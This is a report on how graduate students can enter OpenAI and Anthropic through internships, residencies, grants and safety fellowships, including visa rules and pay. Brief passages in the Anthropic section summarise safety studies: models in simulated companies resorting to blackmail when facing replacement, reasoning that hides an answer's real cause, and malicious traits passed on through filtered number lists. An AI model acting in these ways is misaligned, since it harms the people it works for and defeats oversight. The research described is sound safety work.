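To stay longer than OPT allows, a graduate usually needs an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Companies such as Google compete for these visas under an annual cap of 65,000, plus another 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*. Universities and some non-profit research organisations are exempt, so a new Berkeley PhD can take a postdoctoral post at Stanford without facing the cap, but generally not a job at Google.

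President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions in September 2025, but it would have done little to stop a lab from hiring a graduate already in the country. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, the government soon limited the fee to people outside the United States and exempted those changing from another status, such as a student's. A federal court ruled the fee unlawful in June 2026. The president extended it for another year in September, but another court issued an injunction against it later that month. As of November 23, the government had suspended the fee while litigation continued.

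A second proposal would affect new graduates much more directly. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes a charge of $103,265, on top of existing fees, for every petition that counts towards the annual cap. Brown University (2026) points out that this would include petitions for recent graduates whose employers are subject to the cap. The proposal has no exemption for someone already in the country on a student visa who has interned at the company filing the petition.

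Google could probably afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, given what AI companies now pay people with doctorates. The fee would matter more when two candidates are closely matched and only one needs a visa. It could also push some graduates towards universities, which would remain exempt. The rule was still a proposal in late November, and the American Institute of Physics expects legal challenges, partly because the law has traditionally tied such fees to the cost of processing applications.

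## Interns, Fellows and residents at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI ran a summer internship for students about to finish their degrees, and used it to find people it could soon hire. It has since put more effort into bringing in people from outside AI. Machine learning students at Berkeley and Stanford now seem to have fewer ways to try out the company before graduating, although OpenAI has funded safety research by outsiders since late 2023.

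### Interns and Fellows, 2018–2019

OpenAI wanted its summer 2019 interns to be in the final year of a doctorate or bachelor's degree and able to start work within a year of the internship. This made the internship a trial for a permanent job. A third-year doctoral student at Stanford, with two or three years left, did not meet these criteria.

Interns joined a team for at least three months from May 2019. They contributed to large projects, such as OpenAI's robotics work, and did their own research. OpenAI looked for first-author papers and open-source software, and valued people who could quickly turn an idea into working code in a shared codebase. Students who applied by November 2, 2018 had phone and on-site interviews that autumn and received an answer by December 21. This left international students about five months to arrange permission to work.

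There are no public figures for how many interns OpenAI took or how many it later hired.

The Fellows programme ran alongside the internship and was for people who wanted to move into AI from another field. It was closer to a residency than to today's external fellowships, because Fellows worked inside OpenAI's research teams. Earlier Fellows had come from genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead.

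Fellows who started the six-month programme in February 2019 spent the first two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the project they had proposed, with a mentor's guidance. OpenAI published part of the curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Its author, Josh Achiam, was a Berkeley doctoral student at the time. According to his website, *Just Josh*, he finished the doctorate in 2021 with a dissertation on exploration and safety, and worked mainly on safety as a research scientist at OpenAI. It is unclear whether he first joined the company through a placement.

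The first class of OpenAI Fellows, in summer 2018, had six members, and OpenAI reported that all of them had written or contributed to papers. One of them, Yilun Du, found ways to train energy-based models at a larger scale. These models learn to give realistic data a better score than unrealistic data. OpenAI said it hired "a number" of the class but did not say how many. The second class also had six Fellows, with backgrounds that included classical music, statistics and mathematics, and OpenAI hired all six (OpenAI, 2019).

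OpenAI hired between eight and twelve of its first twelve Fellows, if "a number" means at least two. But by the 2019 round it prioritized applicants who could join full-time afterwards, so a high hiring rate partly reflects whom it admitted.

### The Scholars

OpenAI also ran a Scholars programme for people from groups underrepresented in the field. It chose eight of 550 applicants, or about 1.5%, for the second class in 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). The eight had studied subjects such as literature, philosophy, cell biology and quantum physics, and were fairly new to machine learning. The Scholars directed their own studies with some help from mentors, blogged about their progress, and finished with an open-source project.

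Jackie Hehir, who manages OpenAI's current Residency, said at an OpenAI information session in August 2024 that the Fellows came from neighbouring scientific fields, while the Scholars were working towards PhDs or other higher degrees. The 2019 class of Scholars does not fit that description. Later classes may have been different, or Hehir may have been simplifying.

Some people went through both programmes. Christine McLeavey was a Scholar and then a Fellow in 2018, built the music-generating model MuseNet, and later managed OpenAI's Multimodal team. Jonathan Ward, another former Scholar and Fellow, was due to return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on the Alignment team. Ward is the clearest example of someone who went from these early programmes to a safety team at OpenAI, but has no known link to Berkeley or Stanford.

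When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said that its mentorship programmes had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, who made up one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of at least about 120, small enough that a programme with six or eight places could noticeably change its makeup.

### Sam McCandlish, from Stanford to Anthropic

The best-known early Fellow is probably Sam McCandlish, who was in the first class and later co-founded Anthropic. He took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford. The Org's career summary, *Sam McCandlish*, lists quantum gravity and tensor networks among his research subjects there. It also lists a postdoctoral post at Boston University.

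As a Fellow, McCandlish studied how AI training scales. Training a model on more examples at once takes less time but uses more examples in total. McCandlish found that this trade-off is predictable, which helps researchers decide how many processors to use. He wrote up the work with Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with him.

McCandlish stayed at OpenAI as a research lead until 2020, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. He worked on the AI safety team and built a group that studied scaling. Its work on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and size, helped lead to GPT-3. He went on to Anthropic in 2021.

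OpenAI recruited McCandlish as a trained physicist. Like Daniel Freeman, the Berkeley physicist who went from Google to Anthropic, he was not a machine learning student whom a lab had tried out during his degree. The fellowship probably changed what he worked on, because it took him from physics into machine learning and introduced him to future colleagues. A Stanford student in machine learning could not have followed the same path through the Fellows programme without first leaving the university.

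### The Residency since 2022

OpenAI replaced the Fellows and Scholars programmes with the Residency, whose first group started in April 2022. Residents are salaried employees who start work immediately on a research team's projects, without a two-month curriculum first. Besides the research track, the programme originally had one for software engineers.

Hehir said at the OpenAI session that the company wanted to avoid an "echo chamber" of researchers with a conventional education in AI. It set no formal requirements for degrees or work experience, and had hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. Applicants had to program very well and be comfortable with linear algebra, statistics and probability. The interviews tested mathematics and coding, but differed from those for permanent staff. OpenAI thought the usual interviews would favour people who already knew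 machine learning, which would defeat the purpose of the programme.

OpenAI matches residents with teams before they arrive. Hehir talks to applicants about their skills and interests and looks for a team with room for them. Applicants can't easily judge the teams because much of the research is confidential. Hart Andrin, a mathematician who had worked at hedge funds, interviewed with a couple of teams before becoming a resident in 2023. He said at the session that he could not have chosen between them in advance because he didn't know what any of them did.

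Applicants who care about safety can raise it during matching, and Hehir named safety as an interest some applicants have. However, there is no separate safety track, and OpenAI has not published how many residents joined safety teams.

A resident works closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, starting with a short project. The resident then takes on a larger project that matters to the team, and presents the work halfway through the residency and at the end. Mentors give advice but do not set daily tasks.

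Andrin gave *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper he had not worked on, as an example of a typical project. The researchers trained a second model to judge whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct. They had the main model write many solutions to the same problem and kept the one the second model rated best. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the judging model, look into unexpected results and try again. By the end, the team would have seen the resident carry a piece of research from start to finish in OpenAI's own codebase. Karl Cobbe, from the first class of Fellows, was one of the paper's authors.

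OpenAI expected to take slightly more than 30 residents in 2024, when it had a couple of hundred researchers. Lazarus gives about the same annual number for 2025. In both years, OpenAI paid residents at a rate of $210,000 a year, or about $105,000 for the six-month residency. For the 2026 residency, it offered equity and a salary of $18,300 a month, or nearly $220,000 a year. At that salary, a resident earns as much in a little over two months as a typical doctoral stipend pays in a year.

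Most residents appear to stay. Hehir described the conversion rate as very high but below 100%, and said that everyone who received an offer had accepted it. Some former residents had become managers, and many were mentoring new residents. Lazarus reports that nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, though this doesn't show how many perform well.

Under the more cautious terms for 2026, only "some" residents may be considered for permanent jobs, depending on performance and the company's needs. OpenAI has not published the number of offers for any year, so this may be careful legal wording rather than a change in practice.

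OpenAI's earlier advertisements focused on scientists and engineers changing fields. The advertisement for 2026 also invited hackers, startup founders, and people who had done well in Olympiads or hackathons.

### What this leaves for Berkeley and Stanford students

The Residency is not meant for machine learning students, so Hehir advised researchers whose main work is on AI itself to apply for permanent jobs. Someone who uses AI to study another subject, such as a Berkeley neuroscientist who analyses brain recordings with a neural network, would be a good candidate. Hehir also suggested that the Residency could replace a doctorate in AI for some people.

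The neuroscientist could not stay enrolled during the residency. People with academic jobs can take formal leave, so a doctoral student on leave might also qualify, but Hehir advised waiting for a suitable time. OpenAI usually advertised the Residency in March and October and wanted people who could start within about 60 to 100 days, so a Stanford physicist graduating in June could have applied that March but not the previous October.

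International graduates can do the residency on OPT. OpenAI also supports H-1B transfers and O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability. It does not start the process for a new H-1B or a green card until the resident becomes a permanent employee. A graduate on OPT would therefore use half of the standard 12 months before OpenAI started either process. The STEM extension makes this less of a problem for scientists.

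OpenAI offered doctoral students an internship in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Software Engineer Systems Research Internship, Applied Emerging Talent (Summer 2026)* describes 13 weeks of in-person work in San Francisco, with a possible extension to 26 weeks. Simplify's *Software Engineer Systems Research Intern*, a copy of the listing on a jobs site, lists the pay as $67 an hour. That is about $35,000 for 13 full-time weeks, close to what Google pays.

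The internship was with the Applied team, which turns OpenAI's research into products. Interns were to find ways to make large computer systems faster or more reliable, for example by using graphics processors more efficiently, and measure the results. OpenAI expected them to publish. It counted deep learning as a relevant research area, so many machine learning students could apply, but a student writing a thesis on alignment would have had to spend the summer on a different topic. OpenAI is not known to have publicly listed a doctoral internship on a safety team since 2022, though a team could have arranged one privately.

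Students can work with OpenAI's safety researchers through MATS, an independent programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. On their MATS page, OpenAI researchers Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll offer to supervise projects in the Bay Area on monitoring AI agents and detecting misbehaviour. They welcome doctoral students and allow the resulting paper to become part of a thesis. MATS suits a Berkeley or Stanford student better than anything OpenAI offers during the degree, although the student does not become an OpenAI employee.

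Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team while on leave from a Berkeley doctorate on AI alignment. There is no sign that he went through the Residency, which would have been a poor match for his field.

New graduates in machine learning can apply directly for jobs at OpenAI. Applicants for an alignment researcher job in San Francisco should have a PhD in computer science or a similar field, or equivalent research experience. They also need strong engineering skills and a good understanding of alignment methods. OpenAI looks for these skills at the start, whereas a resident can learn machine learning on the job.

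In 2026 OpenAI advertised permanent research jobs for undergraduates and recent graduates, especially those who had done well in mathematics or programming contests. The salary was $295,000, about a third more than a resident's. New hires were to start in June, train for a month and then choose a team. A Stanford senior with a top result in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, could therefore get a research job at OpenAI without a doctorate or a trial period.

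| Position at Berkeley or Stanford | Most suitable OpenAI route in 2026 | Could it involve safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in computer systems | Summer internship | Unlikely; the advertised post was with the Applied team |
| Doctoral student in AI safety | Safety Fellowship, or MATS with an OpenAI mentor | Yes, but from outside the company |
| New PhD in physics, mathematics or neuroscience | Residency | Possibly, if matched with a safety team |
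| New PhD in machine learning | Permanent job | Yes, if a safety team is hiring |
| Undergraduate with strong contest results | Permanent job in the early-career group | Possibly; depends on the team chosen after training |

### Superalignment grants for graduate students

For a short time, OpenAI paid graduate students to work on alignment at their own universities. In mid-2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. That December, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million fund in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. University labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

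The stipend was almost twice what a doctoral student usually receives. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI particularly wanted people new to it. One suggested topic was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how well a powerful model can learn from a less capable supervisor. Another was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too complex for them to check alone. Students could also propose projects on interpretability, honesty or robustness.

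OpenAI hoped to pay the research money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that students could decide how to spend it. At Berkeley, where a student's funding often depends on an adviser's grants, a student whose adviser had no money for alignment research could have used the fellowship to move into it without changing adviser. In return, OpenAI asked for a short email each quarter and public results at the end.

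The fellowship gave OpenAI little chance to judge students as potential hires. OpenAI invited grant winners to an online chat group with its researchers and planned office hours to discuss their work, but it did not promise each student a mentor. It would have learned about a student mostly from the finished research, much as it would from any other published paper.

Students who had hoped to impress the Superalignment team lost the chance to join it within about two months of the grant awards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the grants at OpenAI, gave the application deadline as February 18, 2024 in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023). OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks, so students should have heard by mid-March. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April. In May, OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to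 The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have paid at least some of the grants. A month after the team closed, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) thanked OpenAI in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* for a Superalignment Fast Grant that supported Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda. The paper, from a group at Princeton, argued that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which makes it easy to get around. The acknowledgement does not specify whether the money came from the student fellowship or an ordinary grant. It is also unclear how many students received fellowships, or whether any were at Berkeley or Stanford.

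OpenAI said that the fellowship would last a year "in the first instance" and that it hoped to continue the programme. No second round is known. It is unclear whether the office hours took place after the team closed.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists Alignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness among OpenAI's safety teams but finds no named successor to Superalignment. The Next Web describes the Mission Alignment team, led by Achiam, as the successor, but OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. A former grant holder could have applied to one of the remaining teams, but would have had to make new contacts there.

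OpenAI later helped fund the Alignment Project, a grant scheme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round and chose 60 projects. The grants support alignment research outside the labs, but they do not replace the student fellowship. Expert reviewers assess full proposals on criteria that include feasibility and the team's ability. A student applying for the first time would probably find this harder than OpenAI's short application.

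### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's newest programme for safety researchers is the Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Priority topics include testing models for safety, overseeing AI agents, protecting privacy and preventing serious misuse.

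Fellows can work remotely or use a workspace at Constellation in Berkeley. This makes the fellowship as convenient for Berkeley students as Anthropic's. Stanford students could also take part without moving, but the workspace is a long trip away. Constellation also handles questions about applications.

The fellowship's dates are less convenient because they overlap with most of Berkeley's autumn semester and the first weeks of its spring semester, and with all of Stanford's autumn quarter and about half of its winter quarter. A student with a teaching job or required courses would struggle to do the fellowship at the same time. It would be easier for a student who has finished their coursework and can use the fellowship project in their thesis.

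OpenAI accepts people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields, and values research ability over credentials. It asks applicants for references, so a doctoral student with a supportive adviser has an advantage over someone working alone. Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, seven weeks before the start, which leaves little time to give up a teaching job or arrange a leave.

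Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's API, the paid service through which outside developers use its models, but have no access to internal systems. They can test how a released model behaves, for example by looking for ways to make an agent ignore its instructions, but they cannot examine an unreleased model or see how OpenAI monitors models during training. As with Anthropic's fellows, this limits what mentors can learn about how a fellow would work inside the company.

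On April 6, 2026, hours before OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media, the New Yorker published an investigation into how the company had closed safety teams. The Next Web notes that the fellowship directs outside researchers towards safety questions without restoring any of the closed teams. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and, in October 2024, its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. OpenAI can hardly have designed the fellowship in a few hours, so the timing does not show that it was a response to the article. The closures also matter to students, because a fellow who hopes for a job needs a safety team that still exists and is hiring when the fellowship ends.

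OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to support independent research and develop new talent, and did not promise jobs. The first fellows are about 12 weeks into the programme and will finish in February, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI will hire any of them.

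## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship began in March 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic has published several figures on how many fellows it hires. Although Anthropic aimed the programme at mid-career people, it has admitted at least one enrolled doctoral student, and some universities now advertise it to their doctoral students.

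### Earlier ways in

Anthropic once offered a residency of six to twelve months for people moving into machine learning from another field. According to *Resident*, an undated advertisement that probably predates the fellowship, applicants had to know Python, linear algebra and calculus, and be able to implement basic deep learning ideas. Anthropic wanted people who would consider a permanent job if the residency went well. The residency was much like OpenAI's, and suited someone already doing a doctorate in machine learning just as poorly. It is unclear how many residents Anthropic took.

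It is also unclear whether doctoral students worked at Anthropic as research interns between 2021 and 2024.

In the year before it launched the fellowship, Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside researchers, who worked with its staff without joining the company. One project, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. People who could not read the story picked the right answer 88% of the time after following a debate, compared with 60% without one.

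Another project, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals the real cause of its answer. The researchers gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Several Anthropic employees had started as outside collaborators of this kind. The fellowship added a timetable, regular pay and an open application.

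### The pilot

Anthropic announced the pilot in December 2024 and took applications until January 20, 2025. It planned to match 10 to 15 fellows with mentors in March and have them work full time for six months. The potential mentors included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024.

Anthropic looked for technical skill and research potential. It listed possible signs of skill, including a strong record in software engineering or open-source work, competition awards and education from a top programme. The last would have helped applicants from Berkeley and Stanford, but Anthropic was equally interested in able people who were new to AI safety.

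Fellows received $2,100 a week and benefits. They shared a research budget of about $10,000 per person per month, mostly for computing and data collected from people. They met their mentors weekly and talked on Slack in between. They worked outside Anthropic's offices, although those in the Bay Area or London could visit regularly. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper, the kind of authorship a doctoral student also needs for a thesis.

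The programme became more explicitly linked to hiring within a few months. For the pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were excited about doing safety research full time afterwards, but did not specify where. By August 2025, it also wanted applicants to be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic.

### Getting in

Anthropic told applicants for the October 2025 cohort in some detail how it would choose among them:

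1. Applicants submitted a form and the names of references by August 17.
2. They took a 90-minute automated coding test in Python, while Anthropic asked their references for written feedback.
3. They had a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning.
4. They discussed research ideas for 15 minutes with a team lead from Alignment Science, the group that does much of Anthropic's alignment research.
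5. They spent five hours on a take-home research project and 30 minutes going over it with Anthropic, which also called their references.

A candidate who completed every stage spent just over eight hours on tests and interviews. The automated test required candidates to rewrite and extend a program as its requirements changed. Anthropic avoided puzzles that reward memorising algorithms. It thought the test was as informative as an interview for some teams.

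*I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025) describes an anonymous applicant's experience of applying to the pilot. The coding test had four levels, and each opened only when the applicant's program passed every check on the previous one. The applicant finished with two minutes left. On a second attempt later that year, the applicant needed only about 35 minutes, so a result may depend quite heavily on practice or day-to-day variation.

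The applicant's first attempt ended at the research discussion. The head of alignment asked two open-ended questions that called for ideas about how language models behave but required no inside knowledge. The applicant was silent for about three minutes on the first and thought of plenty of ideas only after the call. Anthropic then cancelled the remaining stages, a take-home project and an hour-long interview on cultural fit. The August 2025 process had no separate interview on cultural fit. The applicant still received the project by accident. It involved investigating a system through Anthropic's public interface, without seeing its inner workings, and presenting the results.

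A doctoral student's publications therefore count for less in a Fellows application than in one for a Google internship. A Berkeley student who has spent four years on mathematical theory could fail a coding test before discussing research with anyone. Even without papers, a student who writes software quickly and reads widely about language models would do better.

### Constellation's part

For the 2026 cohorts, Constellation hosts fellows in Berkeley and, according to Anthropic, manages applications and interviews. Candidates still provide references, pass technical tests and discuss research.

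Constellation also runs the Astra Fellowship, which places people with mentors from several organisations. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes an application that took about 17 hours. It included an interview with a Google DeepMind researcher and written tests for the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. In a five-hour assessment much like Anthropic's take-home project, applicants received a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation.

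Applicants to Astra can reuse their coding score and references from the MATS mentoring programme, so a second application takes less work. Coding scores may not matter much to mentors, though. One applicant, yeedrag, got full marks on the MATS test but no offer, while others got in with 480 out of 600.

yeedrag also had an offer from another fellowship, ERA, but chose Astra in order to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley. The workspace brings together people whom Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller safety organisations are mentoring. A Berkeley student who works there for four months can meet possible employers from all of them.

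### Choosing a project

Anthropic admits fellows before it matches them with mentors, as Google did with its Brain residents, so applicants need no contacts there.

Anthropic's researchers propose the projects. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for someone to run the programme, who would collect these proposals, ask for comments on them, help choose the best and match them to fellows' skills and interests. Mentors also pitch their ideas to the fellows, who choose a project and help to shape it. Fellows in the October 2025 cohort had to set aside several hours for this matching, even if they planned to start full-time work later.

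Fellows can work on most areas of Anthropic's safety research, including how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors and how to keep models safe when someone tries to misuse them. Some build "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it. Others work on interpretability or on whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection.

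### One project: subliminal learning

Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le studied what one model can pick up from another's output. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who leads a separate research group in Berkeley. It is unclear who first proposed the project.

Companies often train a model on text that another model has written. Cloud, Le and their colleagues tested whether removing any text that shows a fault in the first model is enough to keep the second model from acquiring it.

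In the simplest experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained something other than numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student" model, a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists contained nothing about owls.

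The researchers then repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. They used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, and filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Some of the student's answers to such questions became malicious too.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, which suggests that the lists did not carry a hidden message that any reader could decode. The researchers also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start out identical and one changes slightly, training the other for one small step on the changed model's output will move it in the same direction or not at all, whatever the output is about.

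The paper *Subliminal Learning* came out in July 2025, about four months after the first fellows started. Its main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, which any paying customer could train further, so the fellows didn't need access to Anthropic's internal models.

Cloud is now a researcher on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to MATS, he has a doctorate in statistics from North Carolina State University and did applied research at Amazon and Riot Games. He therefore fits the Anthropic fellowship's original description of a mid-career professional. He was also in MATS, where he worked on controlling which parts of a model learn a particular skill. The Anthropic fellowship probably helped him get the job, but he had already chosen safety research by the time he applied.

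### Other work by fellows

Anthropic can use some fellows' projects more directly than others. One fellow found a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from only a few examples. Anthropic made the method a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced for models that might help someone build weapons.

In another project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could read sensitive information and send emails. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, the programs that control money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown weaknesses.

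Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski helped build and release a tool for tracing some of the steps by which a model reaches an output. Researchers can use it to change a feature inside a supported model and see how that affects the output. A doctoral student at Stanford can use the tool in a thesis without applying to Anthropic.

### How the terms changed

The fellowship became shorter and better paid between 2025 and 2026.

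| | Pilot, March 2025 | Cohort of October 2025 | Cohorts of May and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 2 months, with a possible 4 more | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend in the United States | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Monthly research budget per fellow | About $10,000, pooled | About $15,000 | About $15,000 |
| Place of work | Berkeley or London; elsewhere case by case | Berkeley or London; remote in Canada | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada |
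| Work authorisation | US or UK | US, UK or Canada | US, UK or Canada; no visa sponsorship |

Fellows in the pilot earned about $55,000 over six months, compared with about $65,000 over four months at the 2026 rate. Including the research budget, Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on each fellow in the United States over four months, not counting benefits or the mentor's time.

The 2025 arrangement was riskier for fellows, and much harder to plan around, than a guaranteed four months. Anthropic guaranteed only two months and decided whether to add four more based on how the project was going, so the first two months were effectively a trial. A doctoral student who gave up a semester's teaching job to take part could have been left without an income halfway through the semester.

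In August 2025 Anthropic told applicants that a "third-party talent partner" would employ the fellows, who would have access to health insurance and a retirement plan.

### What this means for an enrolled student

Enrolled students can take part. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reports that Bilgehan Sel, a doctoral student in computer engineering, was one of 32 people in the second cohort. His adviser, Ming Jin, praised his ability to turn complex theory into a working system, which is close to what the take-home project tests. Jin's support also matters because few students can spend four months on someone else's project if their adviser objects.

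Universities have begun to present the programme as an option for students. The University of Chicago lists it for its graduate students. A notice from the University of Southern California's engineering careers office, USC Viterbi (2026), recommended it to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially those finishing in December. This is quite a change from 2024, when Anthropic had mid-career professionals in mind, although the emphasis on new graduates may be USC's rather than Anthropic's.

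The fellowship's usual dates don't fit into a summer. A fellowship from January to May takes up roughly one Berkeley semester, so a Berkeley student could take leave for the spring and return in the autumn. A Stanford student would miss the winter quarter and part of the spring quarter. The July 2026 cohort started on July 20 and would have kept students from either university away until late November. Anthropic invites people who cannot commit to the full four months to apply anyway and explain their constraints, and it considers each request individually.

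A Stanford student can work remotely from near campus and visit the Berkeley workspace occasionally, since Anthropic asks applicants whether they could work there full or part time. But the project still takes 40 hours a week, in addition to any time spent teaching.

International students have a harder time because they must arrange full-time work authorisation themselves. CPT is now largely closed to optional placements, so a student would probably have to use OPT before graduation. Four months of full-time work would use a third of the OPT allowance.

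The fellowship makes more sense for an international student who has just graduated. Someone who finishes at Berkeley in December and has OPT approved in time could start in January and still have eight months of OPT left in May. If Anthropic then offered a permanent job, the graduate could apply for the 24-month STEM extension with Anthropic as the employer. Without an offer, the graduate would have to find another qualifying job fairly quickly.

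Because fellows work with outside tools, mainly public models, and aim to publish, a student can usually continue the project on campus and put it in a thesis. A Google intern needs the company's permission to do either. When the fellowship ends, the student loses the $15,000 a month for computing, which few university labs could replace.

Anthropic wants fellows who are interested in a full-time job, but it does not promise to hold an offer open until the fellow graduates. A student who receives an offer with two years of a doctorate left might have to choose between the job and the degree.

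### What Anthropic has published about results

Anthropic has described its hiring record in several ways as the programme has grown.

| When | Hiring | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| After the first cohort | Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full time | Over 80% of fellows produced papers |
| Call for May and July 2026 cohorts | "In previous cohorts, over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer" | Over 80% "in our previous cohorts" |
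| Call for July 2026 and later | "25-50% of fellows received a full-time offer" in previous cohorts | Over 80% "in one of our earlier cohorts" |
| Call for the January 2027 cohort | "Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts subsequently joined Anthropic" | Over 65% "have published work from their fellowship" |

The figures count both offers and hires, and the share of fellows who join can be lower than the share with offers because some will turn theirs down. Anthropic does not give the number of people behind any of the percentages or say which cohorts "past cohorts" covers. It also reports that many other fellows went on to full-time safety work elsewhere, but does not say how many.

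The programme has grown quickly. The first two cohorts had at most 47 fellows in total, if the first kept to its planned limit of 15. By autumn 2026 the total was above 200, so more than 150 people must have joined after the second cohort. Percentages for the whole programme will increasingly reflect these later fellows, many of whom have only just finished or are still working on their projects.

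The fellowship quickly became a main source of recruits for at least one team, Alignment Science. In its 2025 advertisement for the programme's manager, Anthropic credited the Fellows Program and similar programmes, which it did not name, with "a majority" of the team's recent papers and new hires. People hired through ordinary job applications therefore seem to have been a minority of the team's recent recruits.

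Anthropic does not appear to have published a breakdown of fellows by university, so there is no way to tell how many came from Berkeley or Stanford, how many of those were still doctoral students, or how many joined a safety team. Sel studied in Virginia and Cloud in North Carolina.

### New tracks in 2026

Anthropic first expanded the programme beyond safety by adding a separate security fellowship for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. It wanted these fellows to help defenders use AI to protect software and computer systems. It favoured people who had found security flaws, earned bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) or tested systems by trying to break into them. Pay and length were the same as for safety fellows, and applicants had to choose one programme.

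By April 2026 Anthropic had added tracks in machine learning systems, reinforcement learning and economics. It now considered each applicant for every track by default, but asked for preferences and warned that some tracks might have extra tests.

The requirements also became less specific to safety. Earlier applicants to the safety fellowship had to be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from AI and keen to move into safety research. From April, Anthropic asked applicants across all tracks only to want to make AI safe and beneficial and to be interested in moving into empirical AI research, though it kept reducing catastrophic risk as a motive for the safety track. A student who wants to join a safety team should therefore state that preference clearly, since the reinforcement learning track could lead to a job with little connection to safety.

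### Fellowships for scientists, philosophers and lawyers

In summer 2026 Anthropic ran a STEM Fellows program that resembled an internship. Fellows worked in its San Francisco office from June 15 to September 15 for about $3,800 a week. Anthropic wanted people who had a doctorate in science or engineering, were finishing one, or had equivalent research experience, but they did not need to know machine learning.

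Each fellow had a mentor and a project suited to their field. A materials scientist might notice that Claude, Anthropic's model, reasons badly about whether a material will change from one form to another, and build practice problems to correct this. Fellows also designed tests that a model cannot pass by taking shortcuts, and used Claude on unsolved problems in their own subjects.

The dates fell within Stanford's summer break, but Berkeley students would have missed the first weeks of the autumn semester. Anthropic planned to decide by June 1, only two weeks before the start, so an international student who still needed permission to work would have had little time to get it.

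STEM Fellows had access to internal evaluation tools and worked in the same building as permanent staff, so Anthropic could assess them as potential hires more directly than it can assess safety fellows. But their job was to make Claude better at science, so the fellowship was not a natural route to a safety team.

Anthropic has since created a similar fellowship for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, it will run from January 12 to May 8, 2027, and is again open to people still completing a doctorate. Fellows will write problems whose right answers depend on expert judgement. For example, a philosopher might devise difficult ethical cases, and a lawyer might assemble legal questions about AI policy. Anthropic also counts AI safety among the subjects that need this kind of reasoning.

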